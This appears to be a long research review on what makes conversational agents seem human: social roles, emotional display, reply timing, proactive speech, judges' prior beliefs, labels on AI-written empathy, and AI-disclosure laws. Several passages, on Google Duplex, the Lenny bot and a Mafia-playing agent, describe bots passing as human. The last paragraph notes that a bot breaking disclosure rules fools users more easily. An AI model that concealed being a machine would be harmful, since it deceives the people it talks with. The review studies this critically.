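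An agent can suddenly stop speaking as its persona even when it still has information about that persona. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes an agent that lost the set-up instructions establishing its persona, "Paul", but could still access the earlier conversation. After an ordinary greeting, it referred to Paul as a third party and denied that it could communicate with the user through Discord, a messaging service.

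## Does social skill make an agent seem human?

An agent that tells someone on Discord that it can't communicate through Discord is making a kind of mistake that people rarely make. It has lost track of its persona, where it is, and whom it is talking to.

Social skill here covers following norms, fitting a role, accounting for the situation and speaking at the right time. A bank's chatbot breaks a norm if it greets a customer with "Hey gorgeous", and it steps outside its role if it scolds her for overspending. It fails to account for the situation if it advises her to download the bank's app when she is already using it, and its timing is wrong if it answers half of her question while she is still typing the other half.

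Good manners are only part of social skill, and they may not help an agent pass as human. Players of "Human or Not?" found vulgar bots harder to identify than bots in general, perhaps because they expected software to be polite.

### Fitting a role

*Social Role Awareness in Animated Agents* (Prendinger and Ishizuka, 2001) argues that emotion and personality don't fully explain how people behave. In its example, a secretary rudely refuses to copy a document for an aspirant in her office, then readily agrees to copy one for her manager. She may find both requests equally annoying, and may even dislike the manager, but she is polite because she knows the manager outranks her.

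Prendinger and Ishizuka therefore placed a filter between what an agent feels and what it shows. The filter first calculates the "social threat" from the other person, which is that person's power over the agent (0 to 3) plus the social distance between them (0 to 3). The rule for anger is then

*shown anger* = *felt anger* − (1 + *agreeableness* + *threat*).

Felt anger runs from 1 to 5 and agreeableness from −3 to 3. Suppose an agent is furious (5) and rather unfriendly (−2), but faces the greatest possible threat (6). Its displayed anger is 5 − (1 − 2 + 6) = 0, so it hides its anger completely. Without any threat, the result would be 6, which the program caps at 5.

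The rule for joy is *felt joy* − (*threat* − *agreeableness*), so a friendly agent shows more joy. An agent that is very happy (felt joy 5) but rather unfriendly (agreeableness −2) will show a joy of only 2 to somebody slightly distant (threat 1).

These rules are crude, as Prendinger and Ishizuka admit. Because the rules add power and distance together, a total stranger with no power over the agent inhibits it as much as a close friend who is also its boss. But the filter lets a character feel one thing and show another. Orla, the ship's cook, can complain to visitors about the captain all day, but if he looked into the galley, she would say "Morning, sir" and go on stirring.

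The evidence that this helps is slight. Five people played customers in a virtual coffee shop, where a waiter might snap at a customer for ordering beer but stay calm when his manager refused him a day off. They recognised the characters' roles and noticed when somebody broke the conventions. They did not generally find the characters unbelievable when the filter was off, but they expected some hint of why a waiter would defy his manager. A character who is rude to his manager can apparently remain believable if users can find a reason for it.

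### Reacting to somebody else's bad luck

A larger experiment varied whether an agent reacted appropriately to someone else's misfortune. In *How is Believability of Virtual Agent Related to Warmth, Competence, Personification* (Demeure, Niewiadomski and Pelachaud, 2012), 104 French speakers imagined that their new computer came with an animated assistant called Greta and that they had just lost a card game. They watched videos of her reaction. She might be sad for the user, gloat ("Ah ah, you lost!"), look frightened, or do nothing. Sadness was the appropriate reaction. *Warmth, competence, believability and virtual agents* (Niewiadomski, Demeure and Pelachaud, 2010), an earlier report of the same experiment, defines an appropriate reaction as one that meets social expectations.

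Participants rated Greta on three seven-point scales.

| Greta's reaction | Believability | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | 3.50 | 3.37 | 3.28 |
| Happy | 2.73 | 2.43 | 2.67 |
| Frightened | 2.76 | 2.92 | 2.86 |
| None | 2.05 | 1.55 | 1.72 |

The appropriate reaction scored highest on all three scales, and higher still when Greta expressed it with voice, face and gestures together. Even then, her believability averaged 3.81, just below the middle of the scale.

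Greta was more believable here when she gloated than when she did nothing, although Bates's argument about emotion suggests that the wrong emotion could be worse than none. The comparison is a little unfair, because doing nothing meant ignoring the user's defeat. In 86% of the comments explaining the ratings of that video, participants complained about her lack of emotion. A neutral remark such as "Game over. Another round?" might have been much more believable, but none of the videos included one.

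Psychologists regard warmth and competence as the two main dimensions on which people judge one another. Both correlated strongly with believability, with coefficients from 0.56 to 0.86 for competence and from 0.51 to 0.79 for warmth, depending on the video.

People may find an agent more believable when it seems kind and capable. But Demeure and colleagues warn that participants may not have distinguished between believability, kindness and capability, since somebody who liked a video could have given it high marks for everything. The French questionnaire may have added to the problem by using "crédible", which can also describe a reliable witness, whereas Bates had said that a believable character need not be honest or reliable.

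Greta's role made no difference to the ratings. Some participants read that she was there to help with the game, and others that she just happened to be on the screen. Demeure and colleagues had expected her sympathy to make her seem more competent in the first case and warmer in the second, much as people might see a policeman who picks up their spilled shopping as competent, but a passer-by who does so as kind. Perhaps the scenario was too short for participants to notice her role.

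One part of the experiment tested whether people who found Greta believable also treated her as a person. When the user tries to close the program at the end of the scenario, Greta asks, "Are you sure you want to quit?" This is a routine check when a computer asks it, but it can be a hint to stay when a person does. A preliminary test with 40 students confirmed that people heard the hint more often when the speaker was human.

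Participants who found Greta more believable did not hear the hint more often, as they should have if believability meant treating the agent as human. The correlations were close to zero (0.13, −0.05 and −0.14 for the three emotions). However, a weak relationship could easily go undetected in a sample of about a hundred, and few participants found Greta very believable. The question is still useful because it measures how people interpret an agent without asking them how human it seems, which few questionnaires do.

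### Comparing fourteen features

In *What makes virtual agents believable?*, Bogdanovych, Trescak and Simoff (2016) tested the qualities on the Oz group's list one by one to find out which matter most. They had built a simulation of the Darug people, Aboriginal Australians living near present-day Sydney in 1770, and could switch individual features of the characters on or off.

In the first study, 43 people watched pairs of videos online. In each pair, only one video had a certain feature. When the feature was personality, for example, both videos showed women gathering berries, but only one showed distinct temperaments in their movements, such as melancholic or quick-tempered. Participants said which video was more believable, then rated the characters in each from 1 (definitely human) to 5 (definitely artificial).

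Bogdanovych and colleagues converted each rating into a believability index from 0 to 1:

*index* = (5 − *rating*) / 4.

A rating of 2, "probably human", converts to a score of (5 − 2) / 4 = 0.75. Each video's index is the average score across participants, and the difference between the two indices shows how much the feature added.

| Feature | Index with it | Index without it | Difference | p |
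|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.58 | .002 |
| Change | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.34 | .016 |
| Social context | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.33 | .016 |
| Reacting to events | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.31 | .029 |
| Gestures | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.30 | .077 |
| Visible goals | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.27 | .165 |
| Doing several things at once | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.25 | .225 |
| Voice | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.22 | .374 |
| Consistent expression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.17 | .457 |
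| Being situated in a place | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.17 | .374 |
| Emotion | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.13 | .049 |
| Personality | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.12 | .457 |
| Social relationships | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.11 | .457 |
| Self-motivation | 0.27 | 0.35 | −0.08 | .008 |

Social skill had mixed effects. Behaviour that fitted the social context made a significant difference, but relationships with other characters did not. Physical limits had by far the largest effect. Characters who never seemed to run out of strength had an index of only 0.15, equivalent to an average rating of 4.4, between "probably artificial" and "definitely artificial".

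The table's p-values come from people's choices between the two videos, while the differences come from their ratings, so the table can't be read as a ranking. Emotion is significant with a difference of 0.13, but gestures are not significant with a difference of 0.30. Consistent expression also has a larger difference than emotion, so the study provides no evidence that emotion matters more.

Testing 14 features also gives luck 14 chances. The usual strict correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which leaves about .0036, and in the table only physical limits passes. (The paper's text gives the p-value for reacting to events as .0029 instead of .029. If the text is right, that feature passes too.)

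A more basic problem is that each feature appeared in only one scene. If the berry-gatherers' temperaments were hard to see, the result reflects that video more than the effect of personality. Some participants reported judging the characters by accidental details, such as unnaturally sharp turns or slow movements. Bogdanovych and colleagues acknowledge these problems and call for tests of each feature in many scenes.

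The result for self-motivation is the least reliable. The team couldn't think of a suitable scene with the Darug characters, so they used two Disney cartoons, one in which a bull snorts and then charges of its own accord, and another in which a bull charges because it sees red. Participants therefore had to rate a cartoon bull on a scale from "definitely human" to "definitely artificial", and it is hard to know what they meant by their answers.

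Even the direction of the result is doubtful. 26% of participants chose the self-motivated bull and 62% saw no difference in believability, which leaves about 12% who chose the bull without self-motivation. The paper reports a preference for the bull without self-motivation because its analysis counted "no difference" as a vote against self-motivation. The study is therefore weak evidence that agents shouldn't act on their own initiative.

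### Knowing where one is

In their second study, Bogdanovych and colleagues had people chat with the characters by text. Eleven people talked to agents that were aware of their surroundings, of themselves and of how the interaction was going, and eleven talked to agents that were not. A research assistant steered each participant's avatar through the virtual world and made sure some of the questions concerned these three kinds of awareness.

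The aware agents had an overall index of 0.76, against 0.27 for the others. The gap was nearly the same for each kind of awareness (0.54 for surroundings, 0.49 for self and 0.47 for interaction). This result is the paper's best evidence that a kind of social skill matters, because people held conversations instead of watching videos.

The questions favoured the aware agents, though. An agent with no information about its surroundings will do badly when asked about them, just as the Smallville characters did badly without their memories. The study shows that failing such questions counts against an agent, but not what awareness adds when nobody asks. With 11 people in each group, the size of the difference is also uncertain.

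An index of 0.76 doesn't mean that participants took the aware agents for humans in 76% of cases, as Bogdanovych and colleagues say. The index would be 0.75 if every participant had answered "probably human", or if three-quarters had answered "definitely human" and the rest "definitely artificial". Neither group talked to a real person, so there is no human score to compare with 0.76.

It is also unclear whether the scale measured identity believability. The researchers asked people to consider whether the agents seemed human-like or artificial. Someone who answers "probably human" about a simulated villager may suspect that a person is controlling it, or may only mean that it behaves like a person.

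Basic awareness is much easier to supply now. Jones and Bergen gave their language models a city and the local time, which was enough for the models to make up other details. Asking about the weather was one of the least successful ways to identify the machine.

The Darug villagers' tirelessness is physical rather than social, but a chatbot can seem similarly unlimited if it knows everything or answers a long message instantly. This is only an analogy, though several experiments have tested the effect of reply speed directly.

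### How quickly to reply

In spoken conversation, people typically start to answer within about 0.2 seconds. Speech software was much slower when *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) tested two ways of controlling when a robot speaks. Its 39 participants compared the two systems with each other rather than with a human, because a comparison with a human would not have separated how well the robot timed its turns from the delay caused by its speech software.

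In text, by contrast, a simple chatbot can reply too fast, because a person needs time to read and type. The airline Lufthansa slowed down its chatbot Mildred after customers complained that it replied unnaturally fast. Experiments disagreed about whether delays help. Some found that they made a chatbot seem more human, and others found that they made it less likeable.

Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2022), in *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction*, suspected that the answer depends on what users are used to. In a laboratory in Karlsruhe, 202 students asked a chatbot for help in choosing a mobile phone plan. It replied at once to a third of them and after an average of 2.3 seconds to the rest. The students then rated its social presence on a seven-point scale.

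| Users | Instant replies | Delayed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Had never used a chatbot | 3.12 | 3.80 |
| Had used one before | 4.25 | 3.74 |

Delayed replies raised social presence for novices and lowered it for experienced users. Averaging the two groups would have hidden these effects, because mean social presence was almost the same with instant replies (3.71) as with delayed ones (3.76).

Gnewuch and colleagues explain this by users' expectations. Novices had only chatted with people, so an instant reply seemed odd and drew their attention to the machine. Experienced users expected chatbots to be fast, so the delay seemed odd to them. This is plausible, but the experimenters could not assign people to be novices, and students who had already tried chatbots may have differed in other ways, such as liking technology more. The effect on experienced users is also uncertain, since the data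 are compatible with a drop of anywhere from a negligible amount to a full point.

All the students knew they were talking to a chatbot, so the experiment didn't directly test identity believability. For someone who doesn't know, a very fast reply can reveal that the agent isn't human. A person can't type three paragraphs in a third of a second, and that is true whatever speed the reader is used to.

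Expectations have probably changed again since then, because some language models now visibly take time to reason before they answer. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used GPT-4o for tasks such as writing a slogan or advising a colleague. The first words of each answer appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the answers as more thoughtful (6.09 and 6.11 out of 7) than those who waited 2 seconds (5.76).

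The software created the delay by holding back its output for a set time, and the model did no extra computation. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, much as Zhou and Hu's participants found random corrections thoughtful. Another 14% suspected a technical fault, mostly when the wait was long. Tan and colleagues asked about the quality of the answers, not about how human the assistant seemed, and people can call a computer's answer thoughtful without believing that the computer thinks.

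### What to do while the user waits

When an agent has a body, users also see what it does during the pause. In *Wait for It* (Arora, Lodha and Siddharth, 2026), 18 people in virtual-reality headsets met a character in a café playing a childhood friend visiting from California. They had four conversations with him and had to find out four facts about his life in each. He took about two seconds to answer. During the pause, he did nothing in particular in one conversation, said something like "Hmm" in another, and tapped his fingers or folded his arms and looked around in a third. In the remaining one, a loading symbol turned above his head.

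Participants rated the character as more humanlike when he gestured (3.83 out of 5) than when he had the loading symbol over his head (3.00). They also found him more lifelike when he gestured than when he said "Hmm" or had the symbol. One participant explained that it "felt polite to wait" when he looked as if he were thinking.

The results from Arora and colleagues support avoiding the loading symbol, but not their stronger conclusion that designers should have characters act out the wait with gestures. Gestures did not do significantly better than an ordinary idle pose, although with 18 participants the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

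The spoken fillers did surprisingly badly, given that people criticized artificial speech for lacking "um" and similar sounds. The program picked them at random from 24 recordings, so the character might say "Let me see" in reply to something that needed no thought. But in an earlier robot experiment that Arora and colleagues cite, saying "Let me see" made the robot seem more alive than staying silent did. Fillers may therefore work when they suit what somebody has just said.

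None of these experiments shows how much timing affects identity belief, and the best tests of identity belief can't show it either, because their organisers removed most of the timing cues. Jones and Bergen's software imitated typing delays. Segersven and Henttonen's displayed the human's and the machine's answers together. Li and colleagues evened out the pauses in their recordings and put gaps of about 0.2 seconds between speakers in the artificial conversations they made from scripts. These precautions were sensible, since a machine that answered too fast or too slowly would fail however well it talked. But they leave open how well these machines would do if they had to time their own replies.

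### Speaking without being asked

Most chatbots speak only when somebody writes to them. This works when two speakers take turns, but in a group an agent has to decide whether a remark calls for a reply from it, from somebody else, or from nobody.

*Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) describes an AI that joins conversations unprompted. Participants tried three versions with different conversational styles. One participant enjoyed what felt like the company of a group of excited friends, but complained that the AI talked over people and brought up irrelevant subjects. Another compared a version to an overeager language-exchange partner who didn't understand the social context. A version that waited for a suitable moment seemed more natural.

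All three versions nevertheless had the same median anthropomorphism rating, 5. Equal medians can hide modest differences, but people may not see bad timing as unhuman, since a human language partner can also be overeager. If so, poor social skill can make an agent tiresome without making it seem like a machine.

Other work on agents that take the initiative has mostly measured how much people enjoy them. In *Sensible Agent* (2025), an assistant for augmented-reality glasses offered help unprompted and let users answer with a nod or a tilt of the head. Seven of ten participants found it more engaging. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026) reports high ratings for engagement and empathy and attributes them to the agent's initiative. The ratings alone can't establish this cause, because people might have liked the same agent as much if it had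 waited for them to begin. Users of the Lausanne exercise partner didn't welcome every unprompted message.

*Time to Talk* (2025) comes closest to measuring identity believability. Its agent played Mafia with people in a group chat. In this party game, a few players secretly belong to the mafia and the others try to identify them, so staying silent can look as suspicious as talking too much.

The agent repeatedly prompts a language model to decide whether to send a message. The prompt encourages the agent to talk more if it has been quieter than the other players, and instructs it to speak only when necessary if it has been more talkative. If the model decides to send a message, the agent prompts it again to write one. Over 21 games, the agent sent 211 of the 2,558 messages, and the number and timing of its messages resembled those of the human players.

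The other players failed to identify the agent in more than 40% of cases. If they were picking one suspect from a group of several, random guessing would have failed more often, so they could probably recognise the agent fairly well. It is also unclear how much of the agent's success came from timing and how much from what it wrote. Separating the two would require a second agent that wrote equally good messages but sent them at the wrong moments.

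## How much depends on who is judging and on what they have been told?

Listeners can hear a pause of a second and a half before a reply as a person thinking or as a program processing, depending partly on what they expected before the conversation began.

### The same evidence, opposite verdicts

Suppose Petra and Tom contact the same online shop and each get this reply: "sorry, was on the other line, whats ur order number?" Both think a human agent would write something like this in 30% of chats and a bot in 10%, which makes a human three times as likely as a bot to write it.

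They disagree about how common bots are. Petra has heard that most shops now use them, so before reading anything she puts the chance of a human at 10%. Tom imagines a small family business and puts it at 90%. Bayes' rule combines such a starting guess with the evidence:

*odds of a human after the message* = *odds before it* × (30% / 10%).

Petra's odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, and Tom's go from 9:1 to 27:1.

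| Reader | Chance of a human before the message | Chance after it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petra | 10% | 25% | Machine |
| Somebody with no idea | 50% | 75% | Human |
| Tom | 90% | 96% | Human |

Neither Petra nor Tom has reasoned badly. The message made both of them more inclined to think they were talking to a human, but Petra started with too much doubt for one message to change her mind. A second, equally strong piece of evidence would raise her estimate to 50%.

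Judges can also disagree about how strong the evidence is. If Petra knew that companies told their bots to write "ur", she might think bots were just as likely as people to send the message, so it wouldn't help her decide which had sent it. The Finnish judges, by contrast, mistakenly treated colloquial Finnish as a reliable sign of a human.

Judges also differ in how sure they want to be before treating an agent as human. A contest judge who is afraid of being fooled may answer "machine" even while thinking a human is slightly more likely. A customer who doesn't want to insult an employee may stay polite to an agent they think is probably a bot.

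The three-party imitation game removes one of these differences, because every interrogator knows that exactly one of the two partners is human. In a two-party test, the judges' starting guess depends on what the organisers tell them about the share of partners that are machines. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to guess that share themselves.

### Emma and ChatBotX

In *Living up to the chatbot hype* (2018), Araujo varied a chatbot's manner and how the instructions introduced it. The 175 participants had up to three minutes to get the chatbot to change the delivery address on an invented flower order.

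Some participants talked to "Emma", a chatbot that used informal language, and began and ended the conversation with "hello" and "goodbye". Others talked to "ChatBotX", which used computer-like language and responded to "start" and "quit". The instructions described the chatbot either as just a virtual agent or as one powered by artificial intelligence that used machine learning to hold conversations automatically.

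| Response | Emma compared with ChatBotX | Effect of the AI introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Mindless anthropomorphism (10-point scale) | 1.39 higher | 1.29 lower for ChatBotX, no significant change for Emma |
| Mindful anthropomorphism (7-point scale) | 1.17 higher | No significant change for either |
| Social presence (10-point scale) | No significant difference overall | 0.95 lower for ChatBotX |

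Emma scored higher than the other chatbot by a little over half a standard deviation in mindless anthropomorphism and about two-thirds of one in mindful anthropomorphism. But the average mindful rating across both chatbots was only 3.6 out of 7, so people can't have found Emma very humanlike.

The introduction had no significant main effect on any of the three responses, but it mattered for ChatBotX. Emma had more social presence than ChatBotX only when the instructions described them as AI (a difference of 1.03). Araujo suggests that the words "artificial intelligence" reminded people they were dealing with a machine, and that Emma's human manner outweighed the reminder.

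The experiment can't show which of Emma's features helped, because her name, her language and the greetings changed together. It also doesn't concern identity believability, since all participants had read that they would talk to a virtual agent. "Artificial intelligence" probably suggested something stiffer and less chatty in 2018 than it does to people who now use it every day.

### The same words under two labels

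Other researchers keep a reply the same and change who people think wrote it. In the first of the nine studies by Rubin and colleagues, participants described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and read a response. An AI wrote all the responses, but half the participants believed that another participant had. They found the responses more empathetic than the other half did, by about a third of a standard deviation.

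*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* (Zhao, 2025) repeated this with a newer model and 272 people. On a scale up to 10, the responses averaged about 9.2 with the human label and 8.5 with the AI label, a difference of almost half a standard deviation. People still found a response very empathetic when they believed that a machine had written it.

In Zhao's replication, the AI label significantly lowered ratings of emotional empathy (sharing somebody's feelings) and motivational empathy (wanting to help), but not of cognitive empathy (understanding what somebody feels).

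Suspecting that AI was involved can have some of the same effect as a label. Rubin and colleagues told some people that a human wrote the response, and those in this group who suspected that AI had helped found it less empathetic. Zhao saw a tendency in the same direction, but it was not significant in the smaller sample.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, got a weaker result with advice to someone facing a break-up. They used 50 texts by people and 50 by GPT-4, which was told to sound human, and chose the texts that earlier readers had found most human. In their first experiment, with 641 people, the label made no significant difference to any rating. But they had already excluded 288 people who couldn't correctly recall their instructions, so the label may have been too easy to overlook.

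In the second experiment, with 500 people, Festor and colleagues repeated the label on every page and added a small picture of a robot or a person. This time the AI label lowered ratings of the advice's overall quality (from 3.91 to 3.60 on a five-point scale) and of emotional empathy (from 3.41 to 3.08). They report no significant effect on cognitive or motivational empathy, but they used a strict threshold of p < .01 and the p-values were .04 and .012, so the results don't rule out an effect.

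Readers rated GPT-4's advice higher for quality, cognitive empathy and motivational empathy, whoever they thought had written it. The difference in quality (4.05 versus 3.46) was about twice the effect of the label. These readers were judging advice to a stranger, while Rubin and colleagues' participants had described something that had happened to them. People may care more about who is answering when the problem is their own.

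Labels affect closeness in a similar way. Kleinert et al. had people exchange answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner whose answers the researchers had prepared. Closeness afterwards averaged 3.72 when the partner was labeled an AI and 4.17 when it was labeled human. But closeness rose during the conversation in both cases, by about one point under the AI label and 1.2 points under the human label.

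The averages suggest that the label mattered mostly for partners whose answers came from an AI, and little for those whose answers came from a human. This fits the paper's title, which says that AI outperformed humans only when labelled as human, but the evidence for "only" is weak. The AI's advantage did not differ significantly between the two labels (p = .155), so the experiment does not show whether the AI label removes that advantage.

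At least one benefit of talking to an agent seems not to depend on whether people believe it is human. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people talked about their feelings for 25 minutes and benefited equally whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI. They also describe a study of feeling "heard", in which the AI label lowered people's ratings. But when the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by the AI and by humans, because the AI's better replies made up for the label.

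People still tend to prefer a human when given the choice. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports this preference, and Rubin and colleagues found it too. People evidently want more from a reply than the qualities they rate.

### Doubt and the lack of it on the telephone

In these experiments, the researchers told participants whether they were talking to a human or a machine. Ivarsson and Lindwall (2023), in *Suspicious Minds*, looked at telephone calls in which people had to work this out for themselves or never considered the question.

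The first call comes from Google's 2018 demonstration of Duplex, a service that phones businesses to make bookings. The software asks a hair salon for an appointment and answers "mm-hmm" when the employee asks it to wait a second. Nothing in the recording suggests that she noticed anything odd. The audience at Google's conference, who knew the caller was software, laughed loudly at the "mm-hmm". Google chose this call to impress people, so it shows that such a deception was possible but not how often it worked.

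In the second call, somebody books a table at a restaurant, apparently using Duplex. People who watched a video of the call online listened for signs of a machine and found them. One pointed to a pause of a second and a half near the start, and another to how abruptly the caller got to the point. A sceptic joked that this amazing new technology was called a "phone call", and somebody replied that the sceptic's mistake showed how good the AI had become.

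The sceptic was right. Google also employed human callers, and technology journalists established that this caller was one of them. Viewers thought they were hearing a robot because they expected one. Ivarsson and Lindwall point out that the caller had done nothing wrong and had made the booking without any trouble.

Petra and Tom agreed about how much the message was worth, but people can also disagree about that. At one point the caller starts to say "it's" and changes it to "her first name is Anna". A trusting listener hears an ordinary slip, while a suspicious one can take it for a software fault or a clever imitation of a human slip. Almost anything the caller does will therefore confirm the suspicion.

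The third case is Lenny, a bot that people use to waste telemarketers' time. It plays a short series of recordings of an old man without understanding anything the caller says. Each recording starts when the line has been silent for a second and a half, and after the last one the bot repeats most of the series. In one of the first recordings, the old man says he can barely hear the caller. Callers naturally repeat themselves, so the next recording, "Yes, yes, yes", sounds like an answer.

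Ivarsson and Lindwall draw on an earlier analysis of 200 calls to Lenny, which lasted ten minutes on average. In only 5% of the calls, the caller said outright that they had realised he was a machine. One caller asked for his first name eight times. When Lenny repeated a story about his daughter, callers tended to decide that he was senile before they doubted that he was human.

Lenny's age and bad hearing excuse his failures much as the role of therapist excused ELIZA's ignorance. The callers also had good reason to expect a human, since they had dialled a telephone number to sell something. The 5% may understate how many realised Lenny was not human, because some could have hung up without saying why, and because the calls came from a collection of recordings posted online, which may favour the funnier ones.

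People can make sense of meaningless answers from a human, too. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel invited ten students to ask a trainee counsellor yes-or-no questions about a personal problem. The counsellor was actually an experimenter whose answers came from a table of random numbers. Students generally treated the answers as advice. They sometimes became suspicious when two answers conflicted, but the suspicion faded if a later answer suited them.

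### Humans taken for machines

People are often mistaken for machines, as the restaurant caller was. In "Human or Not?", players mistook about 27% of their human partners for bots, and in Jones and Bergen's first test of GPT-4, judges mistook about a third of the people for machines. At the first Loebner contest, in 1991, three judges classified a woman who was answering questions about Shakespeare as a computer. According to the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, one of them thought no human would know so much about Shakespeare.

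Some of these mistakes are unavoidable. A judge who suspects every fluent writer will catch more machines but also accuse more people. In a game, the judge only loses a point for a false accusation. Ivarsson and Lindwall worry about the same habit spreading to ordinary conversation, where a person has to put up with being treated as a machine. They also conclude that people who instead trust every voice until it proves false will sometimes be deceived and may then stop trusting.

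A person accused of being a machine also has trouble proving otherwise. The restaurant caller could have insisted on being human, but a program could be instructed to do the same.

### How people write to a machine

People's beliefs about their partner change what they say to it. In 2015, Hill, Ford and Farreras compared 100 instant-messaging conversations between people with 100 conversations between people and Cleverbot, a chatbot that anyone could talk to online. People sent Cleverbot more messages, but shorter ones, with a less varied vocabulary and more swearing.

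The comparison is rough because people message their friends to make plans or share news, while many visited Cleverbot to see what it would do. The swearing may therefore reflect the purpose of the conversation more than the partner.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) extends the comparison to language-model assistants. Users' messages to human agents were 14.5% more polite and formal, 5.3% more grammatical and 1.4% richer in vocabulary than their messages to the assistants. Both sets of messages contained about the same amount of detail and emotion, which suggests that people are less courteous to a machine but still give it the information it needs.

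Neither comparison assigned people to their partners at random. Kleinert et al. did, and their participants wrote shorter answers when their partner was labelled an AI, so belief alone can have this effect. The partner's answers in that experiment were fixed in advance. In a real chat, a curt message may well get a curt or generic reply, and a user who expected a machine would then be helping to make the partner sound like one.

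### Do some people anthropomorphise more?

Jones and Bergen found no background characteristic that consistently predicted how well interrogators could tell people from models. There is little other evidence about who mistakes a model for a person or a person for a model. Most research on differences between users measures how warm, present or humanlike a program seems to people who know it is a program.

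One theory holds that people anthropomorphise partly to meet a need for company, so loneliness should matter. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) gives this some support, finding that people with a stronger desire for social connection tended to anthropomorphise their chatbot more. This finding is a correlation, because the researchers could assign people to use a chatbot but not to want company. Wanting connection is also not quite the same as being lonely, and neither implies that a person is easier to fool about what the chatbot is.

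In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) found no significant relation between people's general tendency to anthropomorphise and how much they relied on a language model's suggestions or how they perceived it. They measured this tendency in 985 people with a standard questionnaire that asks, for example, how far a mountain has free will. Perhaps how people think about things like mountains has little to do with how they react to something that can reply to them.

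Basoah and colleagues did find differences between groups. Their participants spoke African American English or Queer slang, and each person got suggestions from two agents, one using the group's own way of speaking and one using standard American English. Queer slang speakers felt more social presence from the agent that used it. African American English speakers felt no such difference, and they trusted the standard English agent more. A feature that makes an agent seem more present to one group may not do so for another, or may seem intrusive.

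The evidence on age is inconsistent. *Can Machines Talk?*, a comparison of ELIZA with five chatbots of the mid-2010s, reports that people under 25 rated the programs' conversation higher than older people did, and that women rated it higher than men did. Festor and colleagues found no effect of age on ratings of empathy in either of their experiments. The two studies measured different qualities in different technology, and neither tested whether people judged their partner to be human.

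Attitudes to AI were a better predictor. In both of Festor and colleagues' experiments, people who thought well of AI gave higher ratings for quality and for all three kinds of empathy. But participants filled in the attitude questionnaire after reading the advice, so a good impression of the texts could have improved their opinion of AI. Some people may also give higher marks to everything.

*Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared about a million social media posts from China and the United States. Chinese users discussed agents more as a source of enjoyment and were generally positive, while American users discussed them more as tools and were ambivalent. The posts came from Weibo and Twitter, whose users are not typical of either country. They also show what people say about agents in public rather than what they believe during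 a conversation.

The same person may also treat an agent differently during a conversation. Rapp, Boldi and colleagues (2023), in *How do people ascribe humanness to chatbots?*, read 1,060 real conversations with a customer-care chatbot that had very few humanlike features. How human users expected it to be depended on what they thought they were doing. Users who believed they were filling in a complaint form wrote differently from those who believed they were talking to an employee, and users changed their approach as the chatbot met or failed to meet their needs. Rapp and colleagues inferred this from the messages without questioning the users, so a polite "good morning" could reflect habit as easily as a belief that somebody was there.

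This may be why fixed characteristics such as age predict so little. A 60-year-old woman phoning her bank has quite different expectations from a 60-year-old woman opening a companion app.

### What disclosure rules can change

Ivarsson and Lindwall recommend that bots always identify themselves, and some laws now require this. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction begins. The duty does not apply if this is already obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect".

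California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and excludes those that only do customer service. If a reasonable person could be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, its operator must give a clear notice that it is not. Operators must always tell users they know are minors that the chatbot is an AI. During long conversations, they must also remind these users at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

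Both laws rely on an imaginary ordinary user, much as Turing relied on an average interrogator. Real users differ in what they find obvious, so this standard is open to dispute. Lenny's recordings fooled people who were trying to sell him something, though nobody who listened to ten of them in a row would have been fooled.

A notice that users read and believe corrects a false belief about the agent's identity, but they may still anthropomorphise it. In Kleinert et al.'s study, closeness still grew under the AI label. Ivarsson and Lindwall mention Woebot, a therapy chatbot scripted to remind users that it was not a real person. Woebot's founder led a study of 36,000 users, one of whom wrote that the chatbot "felt like a real person that showed concern". This user had presumably understood the reminders but felt this way anyway.

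Whether that is a failure depends on what the rule is for. If it is meant to prevent deception, the Woebot user was not deceived about what Woebot was. A notice does little, however, to keep people from becoming attached to software. Cochinescu's proposed test would require more than either law, because users would also have to learn how the agent produces its effect.

Disclosure also changes what people infer when they see no notice. Suppose that half of a country's support chats are with bots, and that the bot identifies itself in 90% of those. Out of every 100 chats, 55 carry no notice, and 50 of those are with humans. A customer who sees no notice can reasonably start from a 91% chance that the agent is human, compared with 50% if no bots identified themselves. A bot that breaks the disclosure rule will therefore fool users more easily than it would have without the rule.
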